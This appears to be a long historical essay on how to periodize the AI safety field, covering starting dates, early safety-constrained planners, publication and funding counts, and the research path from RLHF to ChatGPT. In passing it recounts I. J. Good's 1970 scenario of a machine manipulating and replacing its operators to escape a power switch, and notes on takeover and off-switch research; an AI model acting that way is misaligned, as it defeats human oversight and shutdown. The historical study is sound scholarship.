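One reader of the retrospective kept a boundary at the founding of OpenAI but divided the history into an early, a middle and a late game, according to what safety advocates could still have done to prevent a race. In the early game, they might have persuaded future founders before any laboratory existed to compete with DeepMind. In the middle game, a joint commitment by OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic could have been enough. The release of ChatGPT falls within this period and does not start a new one. The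 late game starts when rivals catch up and a pledge by those three companies could no longer prevent a race. Meta was close behind the leaders in July 2024, and Musk's company xAI was level with some of them a year later.

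## Where the history starts and what becomes prehistory

Ngo's first wave begins in 2005. By then SIAI had existed for five years, and Good had been writing about machines more intelligent than people for over forty. A history that starts earlier counts some of that work as part of the field, and one that starts later can treat even *Superintelligence* as background.

### Four starting dates

*Timeline of AI safety* begins its second period with Turing's 1950 paper because scientists were joining novelists in writing about the subject. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of SIAI, used a stricter rule in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). He listed early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe and left out the 1950 paper because it concerned only whether AI was possible. He did include a 1951 text in which Turing wrote that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". A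 history that starts with Turing's views on danger would therefore begin in 1951.

Two schemes start the organized or formal study of AI safety around 2000. The timeline cites the founding of SIAI, and Burden et al. cite the use of decision theory and Bayesian methods. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the date than two independent reasons would be, because both reasons depend heavily on Yudkowsky, who co-founded SIAI and wrote much of the early formal work.

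Ngo starts the history in 2005 because people were beginning to work out which problems mattered. The year fits only one of his examples, FHI. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and LessWrong came later. The start of machine ethics could also be dated to 2005, since its researchers defined their field at a symposium that autumn.

**2016.** The latest start comes from *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety. In this account, the modern field begins when "Concrete Problems" turned older worries into problems that machine-learning researchers could study by experiment. Everything before it belongs to one of three lineages:

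- Wiener and Good wrote about control. Wiener's worry in 1960 was a machine that pursues a literal goal faster than people can follow, so that they learn too late when to turn it off.
- The engineer Nancy Leveson argued that safety is a property of a whole system and not of any one component. A safe algorithm isn't enough, and engineers have to analyse hazards from end to end.
- Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about the drives that capable agents would tend to share.

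*Superintelligence* was published two years before this history starts, so it becomes prehistory. This is reasonable for a textbook, because a student who wants to run experiments on current systems can begin with papers from 2016 and later. The chapter also credits safety engineers, whom Burden et al. don't discuss. But it mentions neither Yudkowsky nor SIAI, so its account of the field's roots leaves out the people with whom two other schemes begin.

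### Eight works in five schemes

The table below places the same eight works in each scheme to make the differences easier to see. Six have already come up. The other two are Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), a conference paper on planning software, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). *The First Law of Robotics* proposed formal constraints to stop software from doing harm. *Creating Friendly AI* described a design for an AI whose main goal would be to become friendlier.

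"Central" works have a role in the account of the field proper, and "preparatory" works come before the field's start, which for the timeline is the first organization. "Listed" works have an entry in the timeline but no part in its summaries. Entries in plain type reflect what the authors wrote, while those in italics are inferred from a scheme's dates and subject.

| Work | *Timeline of AI safety* | Burden et al. | *Historical Roots (1950–2015)* | Beard and Torres | Ngo's talk |
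| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiener, 1960 | preparatory | absent | preparatory | *preparatory* | *preparatory* |
| Good, 1965 | preparatory | preparatory | preparatory | *preparatory* | *preparatory* |
| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | absent | absent | absent | *absent* | *absent* |
| *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | listed | central | absent | *central* | *preparatory* |
| Machine ethics symposium, 2005 | listed | absent | absent | *absent* | *absent* |
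| Omohundro, 2008 | listed | central | preparatory | *central* | *central* |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | central | central | preparatory | *central* | central |
| "Concrete Problems", 2016 | central | absent | central | *central* | *central* |

The column for Burden et al. covers the main text of their chapter but not its notes. They go straight from Turing to Good because they follow the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Wiener's warning doesn't depend on that idea. Under their criterion, research method, Wiener would still count as preparatory, since he offered neither a formal framework nor experiments.

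Histories of AI safety place *Creating Friendly AI* differently. Burden et al. treat it as an early example of formal work, although they also report that Yudkowsky now considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. Ngo's dates put it four years before the first wave. Beard and Torres include Yudkowsky in the transhumanist wave, but they start that wave with a 2002 paper that appeared slightly after the book.

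Burden et al. and the textbook both describe Omohundro's work and *Superintelligence* as arguments about what capable agents would do. They disagree about these works only because they disagree about where the field starts. One account treats the arguments as the main content of the field's second era, and the other treats them as what people had before they had experiments.

Burden et al. leave "Concrete Problems" out of their text, which may be the most surprising omission. The textbook treats that paper as the beginning, and Burden et al.'s own criterion would give it a prominent place because it encouraged the experimental work that defines their third era. They describe that era through deep learning, *Superintelligence* and later benchmarks.

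The inferred columns are less certain. A technical paper such as Omohundro's doesn't reveal an ethical outlook or a strategy, so we can place it in Beard and Torres's waves or Ngo's only by its date and subject. The omissions from these histories are also inferred. Planning software that deletes files is not an existential risk, and the machine ethicists belonged to neither of the movements Ngo covers.

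### Safety constraints for a planner

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni were computer scientists at the University of Washington who worked on "softbots", software robots that carry out tasks on a computer. Their paper, "The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)", takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one example, a softbot told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

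They added two kinds of constraint to classical planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state of the world to a goal.

The stronger one is called dont-disturb. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*), where *C* is a condition the user cares about, if every instance of *C* that is true at the start is still true after each of the plan's actions. If *C* is the condition that Gore's files are protected from readers, and one of them is already readable, the agent may leave that file as it is but must not expose any others.

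This detail ensures that dont-disturb constraints never conflict, since an agent that changes nothing satisfies all of them. If users could instead demand that conditions be true, their demands might contradict each other, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of such demands is consistent.

Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when, if ever, the effect would break it. This comparison is cheap. The time it takes grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. If there is a possible violation, the planner has four options:

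- **Disavow:** do nothing, if the effect was already true at the start.
- **Confront:** if the action causes the harm only under some condition, plan to make that condition false beforehand.
- **Evade:** arrange for something else to keep the constraint satisfied.
- **Refuse:** leave the action out and look for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose every file must either exist on the disk or have a copy on tape, and the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. It can't disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start, and it can't confront it, because deletion removes the file under all conditions. It can evade the problem by copying the file to tape first. If no safe plan achieves the goal, the agent should disobey the order.

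The weaker constraint, restore, requires an agent to clean up by the end of the plan. For example, an agent that decompresses files to search them should compress them again. The planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal, then adds the cleanup steps. Dont-disturb constraints override direct orders, which override restore constraints.

The clean-up can fail. If two actions would both achieve the goal and only one leaves a mess that can't be undone, the planner may pick that one before it checks for tidiness. Weld and Etzioni could have let the planner go back and choose again, but it might then have to search every possible plan. They said the problem hadn't arisen in the cases they had looked at, because most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible.

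Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which would have let it weigh one harm against another. They decided against it because the agent would then have to find the best plan rather than just an acceptable one, which in the worst case means examining every plan. They cited several researchers who had been trying to make utility-based planning practical since 1991. Decision theory, which Burden et al. associate with the field's second era, was therefore already an option for designers of safe agents in 1994.

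Their method works only for harms that somebody has written down, and only if the agent knows everything relevant about the world and nobody else changes anything. They had no good way to ration resources that a task legitimately uses up. They also made little progress on the second half of Asimov's law, about harm through inaction. An agent that tried to stop people from harming themselves might annoy its users, or spend all its time looking for danger instead of working. They presented the constraints as an illustration of the problem and didn't claim to have found the right way to represent harm.

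Burden et al., the timeline's compilers and *Historical Roots* all leave out this paper. Burden et al. have good reason to, since they are writing about existential safety. But they describe most thought about "the alignment problem" before 2000 as "extremely speculative", and they define alignment broadly enough to include a softbot that deletes its user's files. The paper shows that their description depends on leaving out people who studied ordinary harms, though one paper can't refute a claim about most of the work in a period.

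The timeline labels 1950 to 2000 "scientific speculation + fictional portrayals". But the compilers' rule for choosing events from those years excludes a method for planning software, so the period would look speculative whatever else people were doing.

The textbook's division is the hardest to defend, because Weld and Etzioni turned Asimov's First Law into an algorithm more than twenty years before the textbook's modern field begins. They also asked how the safety of agents related to Leveson's work on software safety, which would connect two of the textbook's three lineages. Yet according to *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, Asimov's laws were "intuition pumps, not engineering", and people named the problem decades before they had methods for it.

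### How the early entries were chosen

The sources used for lists of early work partly explain the omission. The timeline has 24 entries from before SIAI was founded. Eleven of them cite Muehlhauser's writing from 2012 or 2013. A twelfth, for Vinge's 1993 essay, cites LessWrong's *History of AI risk thought*, a wiki article that summarizes Muehlhauser's series of posts. Half of the entries therefore depend on reading that one person did at one organization over about two years.

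The main source is *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which supports six of the 24 entries. Muehlhauser posted it on LessWrong under the name lukeprog on 31 March 2012. He was looking for new ideas about catastrophic risk and labelled old works with the terms of his own day. For example, he described the worm in the 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1* as developing "convergent instrumental subgoals" and making a "treacherous turn". He took the second term from *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom had not yet published. The timeline quotes this description in its own entry, so it also describes the novel in Bostrom's terms.

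One reader doubted the post was worth the effort. Muehlhauser replied that the history could reduce hero worship and show how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently. He had also hoped to find a good idea he hadn't seen elsewhere, but found none. Another reader accused him of cherry-picking by leaving out sceptics. Muehlhauser asked for examples of criticism from before 1993, and the reader answered that nobody argues against an idea before it becomes popular.

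The reply about independent discovery is in tension with the post's introduction, where Muehlhauser says the ideas developed gradually "as they passed from mind to mind". Both can be true of different works, but a list of dates and quotations doesn't show whether a writer had read a predecessor.

Muehlhauser ended the 2012 list in 1993, a year before Weld and Etzioni's paper. The other important source, *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, does mention them, but doesn't describe their work. MIRI published this short post on 18 October 2013, and the timeline's compilers credit it to Muehlhauser. He listed earlier work that Posner did not seem to know, to show how independent Posner's 2004 discussion of AI had been. The list also includes Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), a two-part article on what the laws would mean for information technology.

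The timeline then used this list, from a post about what one author hadn't read, as evidence of what belongs in the field's history. It cites the post in its entries for two books by Moravec, one by Posner, and Blay Whitby's 1996 book on the legal and ethical side of AI. The only reason it gives for including Whitby is that MIRI listed him as "earlier work on the topic" in 2013.

The compilers used only part of the post. The first part of its list has nine authors or pairs of authors, but only Good, Whitby and the computer scientist Edward Fredkin have their own entries from before 2001. The six without one include Clarke and the pair Weld and Etzioni. The compilers know about this gap, since their notes on what is still missing include "maybe more" from the same post.

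### The case for a late start

The argument for starting around 2000 is that a field needs people who read each other's work and can make a living from it. Good's experience supports this. In 1970 he proposed an association to consider the consequences of ultraintelligent machines, and he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. But in 1982 he wrote that "there is not very much written about ethical machines" (quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*). The first AI safety organization was founded thirty years after his proposal.

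The argument is stronger for jobs than for community. The extropians started a mailing list in 1991, and Muehlhauser says its members proposed many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. He thought the list's posts from before 1998 were private, but a reader found some from 1996 and 1997 in the archive. So people who later led the field were talking to each other before anybody could pay them, and much of the record of how they began is missing.

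The argument for starting the history early is that earlier writers had stated the same problems that later researchers studied, sometimes in detail. In 1970 Good explained why a power switch might not keep an ultraintelligent machine under control. The machine could recommend its own operators, have them paid well, choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and eventually replace them with robots. He concluded that people would have to watch the machine's "motivation". Soares and colleagues published a formal analysis of an off switch 45 years later.

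This argument makes it hard to choose a first date. If stating the danger is enough, the history has to start no later than 1863, when Butler recommended destroying every machine. Requiring a formal method is more useful for setting a limit, and Weld and Etzioni's paper meets that requirement. But the paper belonged to planning research, which already had its own conferences and literature, and it doesn't show that anyone thought of AI safety as a separate subject.

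A late start is better for a history of the community, though 1991 is a reasonable choice as well as 2000. Starting late doesn't show that earlier work was only speculation, because that depends on what people wrote, not on whether they formed a group.

### Ancestors and precedents

An earlier work is an ancestor if later researchers used it, directly or through someone else, and a precedent if it only resembles their work. Researchers may cite either kind, so the reason for the citation helps show which one it is.

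Weld and Etzioni's references include both kinds of earlier work. Their method extends existing planning algorithms, including one that Weld had published with a colleague in 1992, so that work is clearly an ancestor. In their conclusion, they also say that a 1988 dissertation by Marc Luria contains a "precursor" of dont-disturb. The citation doesn't show whether they learned from the dissertation or found it when they were writing up their results.

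The date of a citation also affects what it shows about influence. *Timeline of AI safety* bases Wiener's importance on a LessWrong writer noticing his similarity to Yudkowsky in 2013, and on Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell citing him in 2016. Unless somebody finds an earlier connection, this makes Wiener a precedent for Yudkowsky's early work rather than an influence on it. It also suggests that he became a source for people who wrote after 2013. Muehlhauser and Helm's citations of Good's 1959, 1965 and 1970 papers on the intelligence explosion similarly show that he was a standard reference by 2012, when Muehlhauser was compiling his history. Vinge's use of Good in 1993 is much better evidence of influence, because it came before anyone was assembling a canon.

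Later research on side effects can help show whether Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper is an ancestor of that work or only a precedent, since both address much the same question about what a system should leave undisturbed. If the researchers who built tests for side effects took a definition from the paper, or improved on one of its constraints, it is an ancestor. If they mention it only in a list of related work, it is probably a precedent. A total citation count wouldn't settle this, since researchers on software agents have also cited the paper for their own purposes. A lack of citations would be weak evidence against influence, because people also pick up ideas from teachers, colleagues and private mailing lists.

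## Whether counts of people, papers and money show turning points

Yearly totals of papers, people and grants can help show whether the field grew faster, or its work changed, at the dates the schemes use as boundaries. They are less useful for measuring influence, which is a harder question.

A boundary between periods could show up in counts of people, papers or money in three ways. A count can jump once and then grow as before, for example when a donor makes one very large grant. It can start growing at a different rate, or it can grow smoothly while the kind of work changes. Historians seldom say which of these they expect. If AI safety went mainstream from 2013, as in *Timeline of AI safety*, the number of people and the amount of money should grow faster from about then. Burden et al.'s third era requires only that experiments make up a larger share of the work. Beard and Torres's systems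 wave began with a few papers of a new kind, too few to noticeably change any total.

### How steady growth can look like a break

Suppose a field has 10 researchers at the start of 2005 and grows by 30% every year. After *t* years it has 10 × 1.3^*t* researchers. It passes 50 in early 2011, 100 in late 2013 and 500 around the start of 2020.

The number of people in AI safety grew at a constant rate, so the date when it became a field depends entirely on how many people one thinks a field needs. A threshold of 100 people puts the start just before *Superintelligence*, and a threshold of 500 puts it in the year of GPT-3. Either date has a plausible event to credit.

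Steady growth also makes the latest years look exceptional. The imaginary field adds about 118 people between 2019 and 2020, more than its total membership in 2014. If nobody leaves, 73% of its members will have joined in the previous five years, whichever year the historian stops counting.

Dividing each year's figure by the previous year's shows whether the growth rate has changed. If the ratio stays near 1.3, the figure is growing by about 30% a year and there is no turning point, however steep the curve looks.

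### Counts of papers

The longest series comes from Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) at the University of Zagreb. For *AI safety*, they searched three scholarly databases for papers published from 1985 to 2019 on eleven subjects, including AI ethics, AI policy, interpretability and value alignment. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They found a significant increase in research since 2015.

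That is a year after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, but most of these papers have little to do with the book. Interpretability contributed more of the growth than any other subject. *Expert Systems with Applications* and *IEEE Access* published more of the technical papers than any other journals, and common keywords included decision trees and fuzzy systems. There were relatively few papers on interruptibility, the problem of switching a system off, which is much closer to Bostrom's concerns.

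The subjects also began to grow quickly at different times. Work on AI ethics grew steadily from 2003 and rapidly from 2010, while no significant amount of work on AI policy appeared until 2018. Juric and colleagues' curves visibly steepen in 2015, but they relied on descriptive statistics and didn't test that date against alternatives. They also warn that the number of places to publish had been growing.

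The other bibliometric series start too late to test whether 2014 was a turning point. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a machine-learning model to identify safety articles in a large collection of scholarly literature. Its definition of safety is very broad and includes algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), an earlier CSET brief, covered only robustness, interpretability and reward learning.

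ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the data now cover 2019–2024, so each edition adds a new year and drops the oldest. Even CSET's count of all AI publications, which a historian would want as a baseline, starts only in 2016 in Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026).

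*AI Safety for Everyone* reports increasing growth since 2016 among the 383 papers it reviews, but its chart begins in 2015, so there is only one earlier year for comparison. The paper attributes the growth partly to deep learning, though it presents this as an assumption.

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Kirchner and colleagues, covers a narrower literature and reports that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel. Their companion post, *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, reports rapid growth on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The forum opened in 2018, so some of that growth must reflect people starting to use it. Kirchner and colleagues were also surprised to find a recent fall in preprints, which a historian could have taken for the end of a period, but they traced it to a fault in their data.

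| Series | Years | Can it test 2014? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Juric and colleagues | 1985–2019 | Yes, for a very broad field |
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | 2015–2023 | No |
| ETO, successive editions | 2017–2024 | No |
| *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, forum posts | Forum opened in 2018 | No |

### Counts of people

McAleese's post *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 (two half-time workers count as one), including about 300 in technical research. The estimate for 2025 is about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy.

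Both totals depend on judgments about whom to include. After objections to the 2022 figures, the number of people counted at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, fell from 10 to 4. The list of organizations also grew between the two estimates, so some of the apparent increase comes from better counting.

The figures for earlier years are much less reliable. The 2025 model uses each organization's present staff count for every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards. The organizations on the list add up to 56 technical researchers in 2015, more than half of them at DeepMind. In 2016 five more organizations and research groups, including OpenAI, enter the count, and the total jumps to 108.

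That curve shows the field doubling in the year "Concrete Problems" was published, but only because it gives new groups the staff they had nine years later. One person who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI, and the estimate's compiler agreed that the model's figure for that year was too high. These headcounts are a reasonable guide to the field's present size, but not to its turning points before 2020.

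### Seven events in five years

Seven of the events that histories rely on fall between 2012 and 2016: AlexNet, SIAI's renaming, *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference, the founding of OpenAI, Open Philanthropy's choice of AI safety as a focus area, and "Concrete Problems".

The renaming of SIAI is the only event whose year is disputed. SIAI announced its new name at the end of January 2013, so 2013 is the right year for the public change. Histories that give 2012 are only a few weeks off, but using that year matches the event with the wrong annual totals.

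Three main explanations compete for the growth that followed: the technology, the book and the money.

Technology is the explanation for the growth best supported by the counts of papers, because the subjects that grew most are ones machine-learning researchers need for ordinary applications. Juric and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to near-term uses in fields such as transport, medicine and robotics. Deep learning was the third most common keyword in their sample, after machine learning and classification.

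The case that *Superintelligence* was a turning point rests more on testimony, such as Krueger's belief that press coverage of the book forced AI researchers to respond. The counts add a little support. Juric and colleagues describe value alignment as growing suddenly "from relative obscurity", and the book could have made that subject popular. But the amount of work was small, and by then researchers had other reasons to take it up, including new methods for learning what people want.

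The most convenient funding figures are in *A genealogy of AI safety*, a database of 323 events with charts of funding and publications. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave $1.19 million to technical safety in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. The 2017 total includes a single $30 million grant to OpenAI. Without that grant it is $13.2 million, still twice the 2016 total.

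Given these dates, money is unlikely to have caused the rise that began in 2015, since research takes time and the large grants came later. Money could easily have sustained the growth, though, and may have mattered more for the small group worried about existential risk than for interpretability researchers with university salaries. The series also can't show how much the field received before 2015. *A genealogy of AI safety* records almost no money before 2014, although Thiel and Tallinn had been funding SIAI for years.

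Annual totals can't separate these causes. The years 2012 to 2016 give only five totals, fewer than the number of events, and nobody knows how long each event took to have its effect. If researchers took three years to respond to AlexNet and one year to respond to *Superintelligence*, either could explain a rise in 2015.

The causes also reinforced one another, so there may be no good way to say how much of the growth each produced. Bostrom's argument was easier to take seriously once neural networks were improving quickly, and donors and founders responded to both. AI ethics was growing from 2010, before any of the seven events, so at least one part of the broad field was growing for some other reason.

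More detailed records would help show whether money or the book was decisive. If it was money, researchers who won grants in 2015 should have changed subject more often than similar applicants who were turned down. If it was the book, people who entered the field in late 2014 should have mentioned it in applications and letters from the time.

### Growth after 2022

The data for 2022 are better, because several series cover the years before and after it. The preprint figures in the table below come from *A genealogy of AI safety*, which counts each preprint once if it contains any of a set of safety phrases. The conference figures cover ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted all their accepted papers by title and abstract, and put work on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in categories other than safety.

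| Year | Preprints with safety phrases | Safety papers at the three conferences | Share of accepted papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | – | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | – | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 351 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 427 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 890 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | – | 999 | 8.3% |

The number of preprints grew by 22% in 2022, 108% in 2023, 146% in 2024 and 74% in 2025. Unlike the hypothetical field's steady growth, this growth sped up sharply in 2023, though there is only one earlier growth figure to compare it with. The conference share is stronger evidence because it allows for the growth of machine learning as a whole. It rose slowly until 2023 and then almost tripled in a year. If people changed their plans in early 2023, a delay of about a year makes sense, since they had to do the research and get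 it through review.

Some of the increase comes from a change in what people call safety. Preprints on RLHF (training a model towards outputs that people prefer) went from 43 in 2022 to 275 in 2023 and 1,777 in 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety* attributes this rise to RLHF turning from a safety topic into standard practice. Such training methods are also the second-largest category of safety papers at the conferences, after interpretability.

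The people writing the papers changed as well. In 2019, five of the nine conference papers were linked to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text were. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers with no visible tie to the field's own institutions.

The break is harder to find on ETO's much broader definition. ETO reports an "especially big jump in 2023", but the yearly number of articles rose by 315% from 2017 to 2022 and by a nearly identical 312% from 2018 to 2023. If both editions used the same data, the number grew by almost the same percentage in 2023 as in 2018. That could still be faster than in the years between, but it would be a return to an earlier pace. However, the share of articles with American authors fell from 40% to 30% between editions, which suggests that the underlying data changed.

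Estimates of how many people work on AI safety don't put the turning point at ChatGPT's release either. The number of technical researchers starts rising quickly around 2020. The number of people in policy and advocacy seems to grow faster from around 2023, but a straight line fits that series well from 2010 to 2025.

Grants are the weakest evidence for a break at ChatGPT. *A genealogy of AI safety* claims that governance "exploded after ChatGPT", and supports this with governance grants, which rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But these grants grew faster before ChatGPT than after it. They nearly tripled from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only near the end of 2022. In 2023 they rose by 79%.

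The comparison also omits 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found CSET. That commitment is three times the governance total for 2023. Open Philanthropy's technical grants peaked at $81.7 million in 2021, before the supposed turning point. The recorded figure for 2024 is about $28 million, but it was calculated differently, and Open Philanthropy itself reports about $50 million.

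Funding sources changed in 2023, as governments had contributed very little before then. *A genealogy of AI safety* now credits the UK's institute with about $159 million and ARIA, a British research agency, with $74 million. Some of this is announced budgets rather than money already spent, so it can't be added to grants to calculate a growth rate. The new government funding does support a boundary in 2023 based on the source of funding.

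### Which boundaries the numbers support

The numbers give good support to a boundary in 2023 or 2024 for research that calls itself AI safety, and to one around 2015 for a much wider literature on making AI reliable and understandable. They also show a large donor entering the field between 2015 and 2017. They don't support a boundary in 2013. Juric and colleagues cover that year, but the changes they report are in 2003, 2010, 2015 and 2018.

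*Superintelligence* could explain the rise in 2015, but so could several other events. The only series that covers the years before and after 2014 mostly counts papers on other subjects. A historian who keeps 2014 as a boundary therefore needs evidence about what people read and why they changed their work.

Burden et al.'s claim that the field moved towards experiments is also mostly untestable with the available counts. *A genealogy of AI safety* shows foundations and strategy falling from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, which fits the claim. But the 67% is six events out of nine, and the database covers recent years in far more detail. The conference paper counts start in 2019, when the change was already under way. To test the claim properly, somebody would have to classify the safety papers of about 2008 to 2018 by method, year by year.

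Counts can't show whether 2000 was a turning point. SIAI began that year with three founders, too few to be noticeable in any of these totals, even if everything that came later depended on them.

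## Whether ChatGPT began a new period, and whether that period has ended

Research labeled AI safety began growing much faster in 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing doesn't show whether ChatGPT changed how people did safety research or mainly changed who paid attention to it. If only the attention changed, late 2022 began a new period in the field's public history but not in its research.

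### The case for a break

Companies and governments did most of what Rice and Naik list under the last period of *Timeline of AI safety*. In 2023 AI companies began moving towards responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards if its models reach certain levels of dangerous ability. The British government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the UK AI Safety Institute. The American government issued an executive order on AI and created its own institute. At the Bletchley summit in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a joint declaration.

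Open letters and official interest in AI both predated ChatGPT. FLI organized a letter in 2015, and the Obama administration looked into AI in 2016. But the 2015 letter called for more research, while the 2023 letter called on laboratories to stop part of their work. The role of governments changed even more. In 2016 safety researchers could send comments to an official inquiry, and by early 2024 they could apply for government jobs testing new models.

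This passes the earlier test from Le Goff, since it changed who employed people in the field and whom they had to persuade. Passing the test doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the change, because GPT-4 followed within four months and might have had much the same effect on its own.

### One line of research from 2016 to 2022

The methods behind ChatGPT predate it, and people worried about AI safety developed many of them. The table follows the line of work Ngo describes in *What just happened?*

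| Year | Project | What it contributed | Some of the people involved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | "Concrete Problems" | Safety problems that researchers could study by experiment | Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, John Schulman |
| 2017 | RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games | A way to train a system on people's judgments | Christiano, Amodei |
| 2019 | RLHF for language models | The same method applied to text | Geoffrey Irving, Christiano |
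| 2021 | WebGPT | Answering questions with the help of web searches | Schulman, Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu |
| Early 2022 | InstructGPT | Following many kinds of instruction | Schulman, Christiano, Hilton, Wu |
| Late 2022 | ChatGPT | Conversation, free to the public | Schulman |

Two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano (2023) explained his part in RLHF in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He wrote that he had first written about the approach in 2015. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He wanted to show that it could be done, so that people would move on to the harder problem of evaluating work they can't judge for themselves. He considered faking the feedback with an algorithm, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people.

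A first attempt with language models that year looked too weak to scale up. Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started a larger team in 2018 and got results with language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano led the team until he left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike then took over.

The route through WebGPT is less well known. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers Schulman presenting WebGPT as an alignment project, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. This attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. Schulman later led the creation of ChatGPT, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted when introducing him. Someone around the team at the time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback, and OpenAI left out the browsing because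 it was unreliable.

### How RLHF works

The fullest public account of the method as OpenAI used it just before ChatGPT comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages. A model trained this way may respond to a question with more questions, since on the web one question often follows another. They changed its behaviour in three steps:

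1. **Imitation.** About 40 contractors, called labelers, wrote good responses to a sample of requests. The researchers trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts of this kind. This step is supervised fine-tuning.
2. **A model of people's preferences.** The labelers ranked several of the system's responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score.
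3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model responded to about 31,000 further prompts, with no human answers to copy. The reward model scored each response, and an algorithm called PPO, which Schulman had helped to invent, adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

In the second step, if the reward model gives response A the score *a* and response B the score *b*, the predicted probability that a labeler will prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. In the third step, the researchers also penalized the language model for moving too far from the supervised version, because otherwise it could produce strange responses that the reward model overrates.

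The result was InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the response should use only information in the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

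Because InstructGPT had been trained to please the labelers who judged it, Ouyang and colleagues also asked labelers who had produced none of the training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The model still made simple mistakes. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the false premise and offered several theories.

Ouyang and colleagues described this work as alignment research, and the project belonged to OpenAI's alignment team. They were careful to say that the model was aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not with human values in general.

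### The dispute over RLHF's part in ChatGPT

Christiano thinks RLHF made little difference to how useful AI products were at the time. In his view, imitation works nearly as well, cruder tricks can fix many obvious problems, and somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

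Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by this. He saw RLHF as approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and blamed ChatGPT for setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI, was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system. Habryka took this as a sign that others would not have done the work soon.

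Christiano answered that three other factors mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users, whereas it had intended its earlier models for developers. It had also made ChatGPT easy for anyone to try. Finally, the public had not noticed how good GPT-3 was or how much language models had improved since, so public awareness was due to catch up by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

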